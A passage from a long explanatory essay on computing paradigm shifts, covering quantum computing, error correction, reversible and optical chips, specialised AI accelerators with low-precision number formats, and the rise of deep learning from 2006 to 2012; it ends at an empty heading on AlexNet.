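A quantum computer stores information in qubits, such as single ions or tiny superconducting circuits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Describing n qubits takes 2^n numbers, called amplitudes, one for each possible string of n bits. But reading the qubits produces only one string, with a probability equal to the squared size of its amplitude, so an algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers reinforce each other. Researchers know how to do this for only a few kinds of problem.

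The best-known example is finding the prime factors of a large number. RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, is secure only as long as nobody can factor a 2,048-bit number. In 2020, a team used many processor cores to factor an 829-bit number, which would have taken a single core about 2,700 years. A 2,048-bit number would take about 200 billion times as long, according to the usual formula for the running time of the best published method.

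Shor's algorithm, which Peter Shor found in 1994, would reduce this to days. Pappalardo (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, estimates that about 23,000 qubits could break RSA-2048 in 3.14 days, or 611,000 in 1.25 hours. The estimate is for "cat qubits", a superconducting design that suppresses one of the two basic kinds of error, and it assumes that this kind of error never occurs. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives 67,000 or 102,000 qubits for the same task, depending on how much work the machine does in parallel. The 10,000 in its title refers to a smaller machine.

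Under more standard hardware assumptions, estimates fell from 20 million qubits in 2019 to under a million in 2025. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns against comparing such figures with the lowest ones, because designs with fewer qubits often need qubit connections that are harder to build. One proposal with fewer than 100,000 superconducting qubits would also take nearly a month. Still, the algorithms have improved greatly without any change in the machines. Estimates have also fallen for a standard chemistry problem, finding the lowest energy of a molecule that helps bacteria fix nitrogen.

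For most other tasks, the known gain from quantum computing is small or absent. Searching N possibilities for one that passes a test takes an ordinary computer N/2 tries on average. Grover's algorithm needs only about 0.79 × √N, but each quantum step is slow. If one test takes 1,000 error-corrected steps of 10 microseconds, the reaction time that Pappalardo assumes, and an ordinary chip checks 10 billion possibilities a second, the two are equally fast when N is about 2.5 × 10^16, a search that takes two weeks. Against a thousand ordinary chips, the quantum computer is equally fast only when the search takes 39 years. Spreadsheets, databases and web pages would gain even less, because most of their work is moving data in and out.

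### Error correction and the machines of late 2026

Long quantum calculations are impossible without error correction. On Helios, Quantinuum's 98-qubit trapped-ion computer, an operation on two qubits typically fails about 8 times in 10,000, according to *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026). At that rate, a calculation with a million such operations would have about 800 errors.

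An error-correcting code spreads one logical qubit over many physical ones. The machine repeatedly checks whether certain relationships among groups of qubits still hold, without reading the stored information, and an ordinary computer works out which errors best explain the results. A code of distance d can correct any (d − 1)/2 errors, so codes of distance 3, 5 and 7 correct one, two and three errors. But a larger code has more parts that can fail, so it lowers the logical error rate only if the physical error rate, p, is below the code's threshold, p_th, and raises it if p is above. The logical error rate is proportional to (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2), so each increase of two in d divides it by p_th/p.

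Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) measured this on Helios in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*. The logical error rate per round of checking fell from 550 in a million at distance 3 to 38 at distance 5 and 5 at distance 7, about twelvefold per step. Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* reports that Google's Willow chip had 772 errors per million rounds in similar tests. The figure of 5 comes from three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 rounds each, so the true rate could easily be 3 or 9. The team worked out the corrections after the experiment, although its faster decoding programs could have kept up with the machine.

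At distance 7, the code uses 73 of Helios's 98 qubits, including those that check for errors, so the machine can hold only one such logical qubit at a time. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) reports a more compact code that held two logical qubits in 20 physical ones on the same machine, with about 46 errors per million rounds.

Quantinuum projects that 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical qubits with error rates of one in a trillion, according to The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026). If the factor of 12 holds, reaching that rate would take six or seven more steps, to a distance of 19 or 21. Each logical qubit would then need 271 or 331 physical qubits to hold its data, so a hundred would need about 30,000. The checking qubits would double that total unless the machine could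 reuse them. Nobody has tested whether the factor holds at those distances. Thomas Wong, a physicist at Creighton University, thinks known useful applications also require roughly a hundred logical qubits.

Storing information is easier than computing with it. Lavasani and colleagues found about 70 errors per million operations between two logical qubits at distance 5, around a tenth of the physical rate. But they tested only operations from a restricted set that an ordinary computer can simulate efficiently. Useful algorithms also need at least one harder operation, usually the T gate.

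IBM (2026) went further in that direction with the University of Chicago. Its machine ran 468 T gates and 2,415 two-qubit operations on 70 logical qubits. In about 15 minutes, it finished a task that leading classical methods could not complete in a practical time. The task was to sample from a probability distribution designed to be hard for ordinary computers, so the result proves a computational advantage but solves no practical problem. OKDIARIO's *IBM, Oak Ridge y AMD estrenan una plataforma con 120 qubits* reports that a US Department of Energy competition aims for 100 logical qubits and 100,000 hard operations by the end of 2028. That is over 200 times the number of T gates IBM ran, and breaking RSA-2048 would take billions of hard operations.

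A quantum computer would replace conventional machines for a particular problem once it became the cheapest way to get the answer. This could happen for factoring and some chemistry problems. To replace conventional machines generally, quantum computers would need fast quantum methods for ordinary work, and nobody has a convincing candidate. Quantum computers also need conventional ones to decode their errors, so a successful quantum industry would increase demand for silicon chips.

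### Reversible computing

Reversible computing addresses the energy limit by avoiding the erasure of information. An ordinary adder turns 2 and 2 into 4 and discards the inputs, so the result doesn't show whether they were 2 and 2 or 1 and 3. Landauer considered keeping a record of every step to avoid this erasure, but the record would soon fill the memory. His IBM colleague Charles Bennett found a solution in 1973, as Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) explains. The computer runs a calculation forward, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backward, which undoes the intermediate results instead of erasing them. This takes about twice as much computing time, though Bennett later found better compromises between time and memory.

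The saving in a real chip comes mostly from recovering electrical charge. When an ordinary circuit sets a wire of capacitance C to voltage V, it turns ½CV² into heat, and it loses another ½CV² when it resets the wire. If the supply voltage instead rises steadily over a time T, the current is CV/T, and the heat produced in a resistance R is (CV/T)² × R × T, or (RC/T) × CV². When T is 20 times RC, this is a tenth of the ½CV² lost in an ordinary circuit, and doubling T halves the loss.

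The charge also has to flow back to the power supply afterwards. *RENESIS* (2026) explains that the charge has no path back unless the circuit un-computes the bit. A circuit that erases the bit therefore loses the full switching energy, which in today's logic gates is at least 30,000 times the Landauer limit. Reversible logic could be valuable long before ordinary chips approach that limit.

Engineers at MIT built prototypes in the 1990s, and about a dozen programmes have since made test chips of this kind. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, notes that many worked as expected but none became a commercial product. He mainly blames the inductor, the coil that stores the returning energy between cycles, because ordinary coils lose too much of it. He proposes using a superconducting inductor, which might suit the small chips that control qubits at very low temperatures.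 But a large AI accelerator would need hundreds of layers of the superconducting material.

The best recent result comes from Ice River, a test chip from the London company Vaire Computing. In August 2025 it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* measures such chips by a recovery factor, defined as the energy the logic uses in a cycle divided by the energy it loses as heat. An ordinary chip has a factor of 1. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports factors for Ice River of 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, at 500 megahertz. A factor of 1.41 means a saving of 1 − 1/1.41, or 29%, which is consistent with the Science News figure.

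The energy saving is real but small, about what conventional AI chips gain in a year. Ice River also contained only simple circuits. Vaire's cofounder Hannah Earley said in eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy* that the second chip would aim for competitive performance and size.

Earley and her colleague Michael Frank expect AI to suit reversible chips, because a buyer can run many of them slowly in parallel. At present prices, this would cost more than it saves. Five years of electricity for an H100 costs only a tenth as much as the chip. Running it at half speed to halve the energy per operation would save at most a twentieth of the chip's price over the same amount of work, but the buyer would need a second chip to finish in the same time. Reversible computing becomes attractive only if chips get much cheaper, if power cannot be bought at a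 reasonable price, or if recovering energy lets engineers stack logic in layers without overheating. It would count as a replacement if a reversible processor did the work of a current one at a lower total cost. Even then, the processor would still use ordinary transistors as switches, so the shift would be in how engineers organise hardware.

### Optical, analogue and spin-based machines

Optical and analogue chips replace digital multiplication with a physical process, such as light passing through a modulator or current through an adjustable resistance. In 2025 Lightmatter reported an optical processor that ran standard neural networks at 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 80 watts. That is about 0.8 trillion operations per joule, compared with about 1.4 trillion for an H100. An analogue chip that IBM described in 2023 recognised speech at up to 12.4 trillion operations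 per joule, close to Blackwell Ultra's peak with 4-bit numbers. It did so despite much older manufacturing technology, but it ran far smaller networks. Either kind would count as a replacement if it trained or ran the largest AI models more cheaply than digital chips, including the cost of converting signals back to digital form.

The most direct successor to the transistor would be a switch that stores a bit in the magnetic direction, or spin, of electrons instead of their charge. *UMD Researchers Work to ‘Spin’ Up Better Computer…* (Long, 2026) describes a University of Maryland project in which researchers hope to cut energy use by a factor of 100 to 1,000 by flipping spins with a voltage. The US defence research agency DARPA is supporting the project with up to $5.7 million, an amount suited to early research. A general-purpose processor made of such switches and sold at a competitive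 price would be a paradigm shift in Kurzweil's sense.

### The four tests

Silicon transistors as a whole have not reached a limit, although flat ones had by 2011, and this helps explain why the alternatives have advanced slowly. Quanta Magazine reports that support for reversible chips disappeared around 2000, because ordinary chips were improving so fast that industry saw no need for reversible ones. The research pressure Kurzweil describes is real, but it was weak while silicon transistors kept improving.

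Fins and nanosheets do not pass the second test, because they only give the gate better control of the same current. Quantum computers and spin-based switches pass it because they work in a fundamentally different way, but they have not replaced the silicon transistor.

On the third test, the redesigned transistors let density keep growing, but at a falling rate. Ice River's saving is a one-time gain that would change the rate of growth only if each later chip recovered a larger share of its energy. A quantum computer's advantage in factoring grows with the length of the number being factored, not with time.

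Matching N2's performance with the previous generation of chips takes 33% to 43% more electricity, a modest increase. Matching it with flat transistors from 2011 would take about 140 times as much, though most of that gap comes from smaller features and better circuit design. Quantum factoring is the only case that no increase in conventional resources could match. Breaking one RSA-2048 key with today's processors would take about 600 trillion core-years, by the figures above.

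## Specialised chips and low-precision arithmetic

Chips still use silicon transistors, but designers have learned to do far more arithmetic with them. Since 2015 they have built chips mainly to multiply matrices, and have shortened the numbers these chips multiply from 32 bits to as few as 4. NVIDIA credits these two changes with most of a thousandfold gain in speed over ten years. Both changes have natural limits, and the newest chips are already close to them.

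### The cost of an instruction

A general-purpose processor uses very little of its energy for arithmetic, because it also has to fetch and decode each instruction, find the numbers it needs and predict which instructions will come next. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, NVIDIA's chief scientist Bill Dally (2023) reported that one instruction on a phone processor takes about 250 picojoules. Adding two 16-bit whole numbers takes only 0.032 picojoules of that, so 99.99% of the energy is overhead.

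A GPU uses less energy for control, about 30 picojoules per instruction. If the instruction multiplies two 16-bit numbers and adds the product to a third, the arithmetic takes 1.5 picojoules, so the control overhead is still 20 times as large. But if an instruction multiplies two small matrices, the arithmetic takes 110 picojoules, and the same overhead adds only about a quarter to that.

### Google's grid of multipliers

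In 2013 Google calculated that it would have to double its data centres if each user did three minutes of voice search a day. Its engineers designed, built and installed a special chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in 15 months. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the first version, which Google had used since 2015. It could run neural networks but not train them.

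The TPU's main part is a grid of 256 by 256 cells, each of which multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the product to a running sum. At 700 million steps a second, the 65,536 cells perform about 92 trillion operations a second, counting each multiplication and addition separately. Control circuits take up only 2% of the chip.

Engineers call such a grid a systolic array because data moves through it in regular pulses. A neural network repeatedly multiplies a list of inputs by a matrix of weights (its parameters). To do this, the TPU first loads one weight into each cell, and then the inputs enter from the left. Each cell multiplies the input by its weight, adds the sum arriving from above, and passes the new sum to the cell below and the input to the cell on its right.

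In a grid of two by two cells, suppose the weights are 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row, and the inputs are 5 and 6:

1. The 5 enters the top left cell, which computes 5 × 1 = 5 and passes this sum down.
2. The 5 moves right, where the next cell computes 5 × 2 = 10. Meanwhile the 6 enters the bottom left cell, which computes 6 × 3 + 5 = 23, the first result.
3. The 6 moves right, and the last cell computes 6 × 4 + 10 = 34, the second result.

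The chip reads each input from memory once and uses it in every column. By Dally's figures, reading an 8-bit number from a large on-chip memory takes about 12.5 picojoules, some 60 times the energy needed to multiply it. Sharing each read across 256 columns reduces the reading energy to 0.05 picojoules per multiplication.

Jouppi and colleagues tested six programs that represented 95% of Google's use of neural networks. On average, weighted by how much Google used each program, the TPU was 29 times as fast as an 18-core Intel processor and 15 times as fast as an NVIDIA K80, a GPU of the time. The whole TPU server did 17 to 34 times as much work per watt as the Intel server. Part of the advantage came from the TPU's use of shorter numbers than the 32-bit ones the K80 was designed for.

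The gain also varied between programs, from 71-fold for an image network to 1.2-fold for a program that processed sequences step by step. Four of the six programs spent much of their time waiting for weights from memory. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that four times the memory bandwidth would have tripled average performance, and that a grid of 512 by 512 cells would have slightly reduced it.

NVIDIA added its own matrix units, called tensor cores, to its GPUs in 2017. *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019) explains that both of the matrices being multiplied move through NVIDIA's grid, whereas the TPU keeps one in place. In Epoch AI's data, the first GPU with tensor cores, the V100, performs about 120 trillion 16-bit operations a second on its matrix units and 31 trillion on its ordinary units.

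### Number formats from 32 bits to 4

Most of these formats store a number in a binary version of scientific notation. The number 6.5 is 1.101 × 2² in binary. A format has one bit for the sign, several for the exponent (whose value here is 2) and several for the fraction (the digits 101). The 1 before the point is always there, so the chip doesn't store it. Extra exponent bits let a format cover a wider range of numbers, and extra fraction bits let it represent them more precisely.

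To multiply two such numbers, a chip adds their exponents and uses long multiplication on their fractions, multiplying every bit of one fraction by every bit of the other. The number of these one-bit products therefore grows with the square of the fraction's length.

| Format | Sign, exponent and fraction bits | One-bit products per multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 1, 8, 23 | 24 × 24 = 576 |
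| 16-bit | 1, 5, 10 | 11 × 11 = 121 |
| 8-bit (the more precise version) | 1, 4, 3 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| 4-bit | 1, 2, 1 | 2 × 2 = 4 |

Going from 32 bits to 16 should therefore shrink the multiplier by a factor of 4.8. In the circuits Dally lists, the area falls from 7,700 to 1,640 square micrometres, a factor of 4.7. Integer adders and memory traffic shrink only in proportion to the number of bits, so the whole chip gains less than the multiplier does.

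A 4-bit number of this kind can have only eight sizes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. NVIDIA's version, NVFP4, compensates by giving every group of 16 numbers a shared scale factor. Neural networks can work with such rough numbers because each result is a sum of many products, and the rounding errors partly cancel. Training is more sensitive to rounding. The smallest 16-bit number above 1 is about 1.001, so if a training step adds 0.0001 to a weight of 1, ordinary rounding discards the change. Developers avoid this by keeping a more precise copy of the weights, or by rounding up or down at random so that the result is correct on average.

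### NVIDIA's thousandfold gain

Dally compared NVIDIA's K20X of 2012, which performed about 4 trillion 32-bit operations a second, with its H100 of 2022, which performs up to 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The breakdown is NVIDIA's own. The last column gives each factor's share of the ten doublings that make up a thousandfold increase.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the doublings |
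|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 40% |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5 | 37% |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5 | 13% |
| Sparsity (skipping zeros) | 2 | 10% |

Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post on NVIDIA's blog, calls this a "tectonic shift" because engineers a generation ago essentially relied on smaller and faster transistors. But the total is generous, because it counts an 8-bit operation as equal to a 32-bit one and includes a factor for sparsity that applies only if two of every four weights are zero.

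The figure for manufacturing also looks low. In Epoch AI's data, the ordinary 32-bit speed of the same two chips rose 17-fold, from 3.9 to 67 trillion operations a second. Neither matrix units nor shorter numbers can explain that increase, and the rest of the gain is a factor of about 60. Better transistors probably also contributed to the gains that Dally credits to instructions, since matrix units need space that older chips did not have.

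Measurements across many chips also show a steady trend with jumps. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that the 32-bit speed of 47 accelerators had doubled every 2.3 years, about the pace of Moore's law. On the same chip, 16-bit matrix units were on average 8 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 8-bit ones 13 times and 4-bit ones 18 times. At the steady rate, an eightfold gain would take about seven years. Memory bandwidth doubled only about every four years, so the shortage of bandwidth that held back the first TPU has become more common.

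In its price-performance figures, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it processes, so halving the bits to double the speed doesn't improve the result. Even by this measure, NVIDIA's 2025 GB300 gives 37 times as much performance per dollar as its 2016 P100.

### How much is left

Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, and only two more are possible before a number is a single bit long. Those two would make chips 4 times faster if each doubles the speed, or 16 times faster if each quadruples it, as in Dally's account of the steps from 32 bits to 8. At 36% a year, Epoch AI's growth rate for 16-bit speed, chips would make the same gains without lowering precision in four and a half or nine years.

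The lower figure is more realistic. A 4-bit multiplier has only four one-bit products to compute, so most of the remaining work is adding and moving numbers, which shrinks much more slowly. NVIDIA's Rubin chip already shows the smaller gain. According to NVIDIA's specifications, it trains models twice as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, at 35 × 10^15 operations a second instead of 17.5 × 10^15.

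Larger instructions offer even less room for further improvement. If overhead adds only a quarter to the energy of the arithmetic, removing all of it would improve efficiency by a factor of about 1.3. The two largest sources of NVIDIA's thousandfold gain are therefore nearly used up, and rearranging the same arithmetic cannot restore them.

Training may need more precision than the smallest number formats provide. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) estimated that 7 to 8 bits make the best use of a training budget, whatever its size, and that going below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large, which would cancel the gain in speed. NVIDIA then reported in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) that it had trained models with billions of parameters on trillions of words and word fragments in 4-bit arithmetic, with about the same accuracy as in 8-bit. Nobody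 has shown the same for 2-bit arithmetic.

Two studies suggest that larger training runs need more bits per number. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the most efficient precision rises with the amount of data. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) found that it rises with the amount of computation. A larger model and more data reduce other errors but not the error from low-precision arithmetic, which eventually outweighs the benefit of the computation saved. If these findings hold, the largest runs would be the first to need more bits again.

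The effect of low precision on error is still unsettled. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026) found in a theoretical analysis that using fewer bits per number need not impose a minimum error, depending on where in the calculation the rounding happens. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compared 4-bit training methods, but only on medium-sized models.

Dally favours storing numbers as logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition and reduces the worst rounding error of a 4-bit number from 33% to 9%. A tiny NVIDIA test chip running at low voltage has reached 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, about nine times Blackwell Ultra's rated figure, but half of its inputs were set to zero and it did not have to load a large model from main memory.

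### The accelerator wall

The gains from specialisation may be running out more generally. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, divided the improvement in various specialised chips by the improvement that better transistors alone would have given. Bitcoin-mining chips became 510 times as fast per square millimetre in about four years, but better transistors account for a factor of 307. Better design contributed a factor of only 1.7, and nothing in the last two years of that period. The best video decoders improved by less than better transistors alone would have given.

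The large gain from specialisation came at the start. Fuchs and Wentzlaff's figures imply that the first specialised Bitcoin chips were about 1,000 times as fast as general-purpose processors. Designers then had few ways to improve the chips further, because every miner computes the same fixed function. SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, calls this "computational confinement". Fuchs and Wentzlaff projected that once transistors stopped improving, specialised chips for neural networks that process images would become only 2.1 to 3.4 times faster.

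*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the importance of transistors. It calculates that moving a chip from 12-nanometre to 3-nanometre manufacturing speeds up language models at most 2.9-fold, although arithmetic alone becomes 14.5 times as fast. About 26% of the running time depends on memory bandwidth, which doesn't improve, so even infinitely fast arithmetic could not speed up the models more than 3.8-fold (1/0.26). The article also describes a 12-nanometre design that would outperform the H100, which uses much newer manufacturing, but the design exists only as a simulation.

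These results conflict less than they seem to. Design contributed much more in NVIDIA's case because developers of neural networks could change the calculation to suit the chip, by shortening numbers or skipping zeros, whereas Bitcoin miners have to compute an exact answer. The wall has also arrived later than Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected. They assumed that transistors would stop improving at the 5-nanometre generation, but manufacturers have since gone two generations further.

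The chips of 2026 still provide some evidence for the wall. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*, Rubin trains models 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell in 4-bit arithmetic. The published specifications show only a 1.6-fold gain in 16-bit arithmetic. Most of the improvement in training speed therefore came from giving more of the chip to 4-bit units, which designers cannot keep doing forever.

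In a follow-up, *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization*, Yu and Wentzlaff (2026) modelled the next eight generations of transistors. To keep improving performance at the past rate, chips would need at least 78 times the area and cost 117 times as much to make. They think liquid cooling would allow a few stacked layers of circuits, but they recommend less specialised chips that owners can reconfigure and keep for longer.

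### Fast and slow lanes

Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, object to the economic effects of specialised chips. For decades, everyone bought the same kind of processor, and the sales paid for improvements that everyone could use. When some users switch to specialised chips, less money goes into developing general-purpose processors, so they improve more slowly and more users have a reason to switch.

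Their calculation starts from the fixed cost of a specialised chip, about $80 million with the best manufacturing technology of 2018. When ordinary processors improved by 48% a year, they soon caught up, so a specialised chip twice as fast paid off only if its maker produced about a million. When ordinary processors improve by only 8% a year, 81,000 chips are enough. For a chip 100 times as fast, the same slowdown reduces the number needed from 83,000 to 15,000.

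Work that cannot use specialised chips stays in what Thompson and Spanuth call the slow lane. This includes databases, whose calculations are poorly suited to specialised hardware, and the work of scientists with unusual problems, who would buy too few chips to justify making them. Hennessy and colleagues' figures for processors since 2015 show that the slow lane is real. Cloud companies can help some small users by renting out specialised chips.

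Thompson and Spanuth's prediction about manufacturing has held up less well. They expected rising costs to force chip makers to slow down dramatically within about ten years, and cited a forecast that 5-nanometre chips would reach large-scale production by 2026. TSMC reached that stage in 2020 and has since moved on to its 2-nanometre process, N2. AI companies' demand for specialised chips has helped to pay for factories that also make general-purpose processors.

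### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) says a research idea wins the lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available machines and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker argues that neural networks lost for decades because ordinary processors handled large matrix multiplications badly. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

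Chips built for the now dominant neural networks may hinder the approaches that come next. Hooker's example is capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to help image recognition cope with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on general-purpose processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. Hooker concedes that it is hard to show that a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

Epoch AI's data, however, make it easy to estimate how much speed a method loses if it cannot use a chip's matrix units. Dividing the 16-bit speed of those units by the chip's ordinary 32-bit speed gives a factor of about 8 for the V100 of 2017, 15 for the H100 of 2022 and 31 for Blackwell Ultra in 2025. If the new methods Yudkowsky expects do not rely on matrices, they would therefore have to be about 30 times as efficient as matrix-based methods to match them on Blackwell Ultra.

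Specialised chips put methods that avoid matrix multiplication at a disadvantage, but not new methods in general. In July 2016 none of the main programs on Google's TPUs was a transformer, because nobody had published the design yet. Transformers soon replaced many of those programs, and they ran well on matrix units because they consist mostly of matrix multiplications. Chip makers have also adapted to researchers. Hooker predicted that hardware would soon support sparsity, and NVIDIA's main chips have done so since 2020.

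### The four tests

General-purpose processors had reached a limit by 2013, and Google could not meet the demand it expected without an enormous building programme. GPUs were still improving, so the case that specialised chips were necessary is weaker when the alternative is GPUs.

Specialised chips changed how data reaches the arithmetic units. In a systolic array, one instruction starts thousands of multiplications, and numbers pass from cell to cell without returning to memory. But engineers had published the idea by 1980, and the cells use ordinary transistors. As with multicore chips, the shift was in how hardware is organised, though lower-precision numbers also required developers to change how they train their models.

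On the third test, each shorter number format and each larger instruction brought a one-time gain in speed. Several of these gains in a row doubled speed every year for a decade, which looked like a faster rate of growth, while 32-bit speed kept growing at its old rate. Without more such gains, growth should slow towards that rate, roughly 35% a year.

Google would have needed about 29 times as many Intel processors, or 15 times as many GPUs, to match its TPUs in 2015. A rich company could have paid for that if it valued the service highly enough. The gap is wider now. Matching one Blackwell Ultra running 4-bit arithmetic would take nearly 190 chips limited to its ordinary 32-bit speed, and at that ratio a $1 billion data centre would cost about $190 billion.

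## Deep learning, 2006 to 2012

Google and NVIDIA built chips to multiply matrices because neural networks had become a reliable way to turn more computation into better results. In 2006 hardly any machine learning method could do this. Networks with many layers might have, but they were very hard to train. By 2012 researchers could train them. This change is a strong candidate for a paradigm shift in Yudkowsky's sense.

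Each unit in a neural network applies a simple curve, called the activation function, to the weighted sum of its inputs. A shallow network has one or two layers of units between input and output, and a deep one has more.

### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 the film-rental company Netflix offered a million dollars for a program that predicted customers' ratings 10% more accurately than its own. Contestants received 100 million ratings that 480,000 customers had given to 17,000 films, and had to predict 3 million more. After a year, the leading entry was 8.43% better than Netflix's program.

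According to *The Million Dollar Programming Prize* (Bell, Bennett and colleagues, 2009), most of the 107 models were of two kinds. Nearest-neighbour models predicted a customer's rating of a film from the same customer's ratings of similar films. They usually worked best with 50 or fewer similar films, so they could not use all of a customer's ratings. Factor models gave each film and each customer a few dozen scores, for qualities such as comedy or action, and predicted a high rating where the two sets of scores matched.

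Most of the models added little. The team reported, in a passage quoted in *Bellkor algorithm overview* (2008), that 11 of the results were enough for an 8% improvement. The other 96 together added less than half a percentage point. The winners of a related contest in 2007 also wrote, in ERCIM News' *Who Rated What*, that improvement became harder beyond a certain point because very different techniques found very similar patterns.

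Yudkowsky's claim that a single larger model was no use is a little too strong. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) found in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* that every factor model they tested became more accurate as they enlarged it. But none got its typical error below 0.875 stars, compared with 0.9514 for Netflix's own program and the 0.8563 required for the prize.

Contestants for the Netflix Prize already had the training method that deep learning uses, because an early competitor, Simon Funk, had popularised gradient descent for factor models. People rate films inconsistently, which may also have limited how accurate predictions could be, and deep learning never improved rating prediction as much as it improved image recognition. The contest is better evidence of how developers used extra computation in 2007 than of a fault in their methods.

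### Why shallow methods levelled off

Image recognition gives clearer evidence. The leading general-purpose method of the time was the support vector machine (SVM), which Bengio and LeCun (2007), in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, describe as little more than a template matcher. An SVM keeps some of its training examples, x₁, x₂ and so on, as templates. To classify a new picture x, it calculates

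f(x) = b + α₁K(x, x₁) + α₂K(x, x₂) + …

where K measures how similar two pictures are, and training sets the weights α and the constant b.

The usual similarity measures compare pictures pixel by pixel, which is a poor guide to shape. A letter U has more pixels in common with an O in the same place than with another U shifted a few pixels to one side. The machine therefore needs a template close to every variation it may be given. If a letter can vary in six independent ways, such as position, size and slant, and each needs ten steps, covering every combination takes 10^6 templates. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, in *The Curse of Dimensionality for Local Kernel Machines*, extended this argument to a large class of methods that rely on nearby examples.

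Longer training cannot make up for missing templates. An SVM's training problem has a single best solution, and once the computer has found it, more computation on the same examples changes nothing. For this reason, Yudkowsky argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that one could have ruled out SVMs early as a route to AGI.

Extra layers can greatly reduce the number of units needed. Bengio and LeCun's example is a circuit that decides whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. For 20 bits, a deep circuit can take the bits one after another and needs only 19 gates, while a two-layer circuit has to list all 2^19 (524,288) patterns with an odd number of ones. SVMs with the most popular similarity measure face the same exponential growth. *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* points out that a shallow neural network can turn into an SVM as the number of units becomes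 large, so widening the network doesn't avoid this growth.

Counting ones is an artificial task, and the gap was much smaller on an easy real task, recognizing handwritten digits. The table gives error rates that Bengio and LeCun collected for 10,000 digits. Convolutional networks are deep networks designed for images.

| Method | Original training digits | With distorted copies added |
|---|---|---|
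| Network with one layer of 800 hidden units | 1.6% | 0.70% |
| SVM | 1.4% | 0.67% |
| Best convolutional network | 0.60% | 0.39% |

Shallow methods still improved a good deal with more data, but these digits were centred and about the same size, which suits templates unusually well.

### Vanishing gradients

Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which is how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. A weight with a larger gradient moves further at each step. Backpropagation computes the gradients from the last layer backwards, multiplying at each layer by that layer's weights and by the slope of the activation function.

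In older networks, the activation function was often a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any input to a value between 0 and 1. Its slope is never more than 1/4, so in a chain with one unit per layer and weights of 1, the gradient shrinks at least fourfold at every layer. After ten layers it is at least a million times smaller, and the early layers barely learn. Larger training steps would disrupt the later layers, whose gradients are still large. If the weights are large enough that each layer doubles the gradient, ten layers multiply it by 1,024 and training becomes unstable.

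Sepp Hochreiter, then a student in Munich, analysed this problem in 1991. In 2007 Bengio and LeCun gave another common explanation, that training got stuck where no small change to the network's weights reduced the error much. They agreed that deep networks generally did no better than shallow ones, and often did worse.

In 2006, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues avoided the problem by first training one layer at a time, so that no gradient had to cross more than one layer. The first layer learned to encode its inputs so that they could be reconstructed, the second did the same with the first layer's output, and so on. Ordinary gradient descent then adjusted the whole network, starting from these weights instead of random ones. Bengio and LeCun reported that this pretraining worked clearly better than starting from random weights. Training each layer to predict the labels worked less well than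 training it to reconstruct its inputs, probably because it discarded information that later layers needed.

Two simpler changes soon made pretraining unnecessary for many tasks. One was an activation function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope is 1 for positive sums, so it does not shrink the gradient there.

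The other change was choosing better starting weights, which Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio studied in 2010. If each unit sums n inputs using random weights of variance v, each layer multiplies the signal's variance by about nv, leaving aside the activation function. With 1,000 inputs and v = 0.0001, that factor is 0.1, and after ten layers the signal's typical size, which is the square root of its variance, is 100,000 times smaller. With v = 1/1,000, the factor is 1 and the signal keeps its size.

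Convolutional networks had mostly avoided the problem. Their units process small patches of an image and reuse the same weights across it. Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained such networks since 1989, typically with five to seven layers, and banks used them to read cheques. In lecture slides from that August, LeCun (2006) wrote that backpropagation could train deep networks "reasonably well", and better if they had this kind of structure. Yudkowsky's statement that deeper networks did not work at the time is right about most designs but wrong about convolutional networks, which soon outperformed the others.

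### AlexNet

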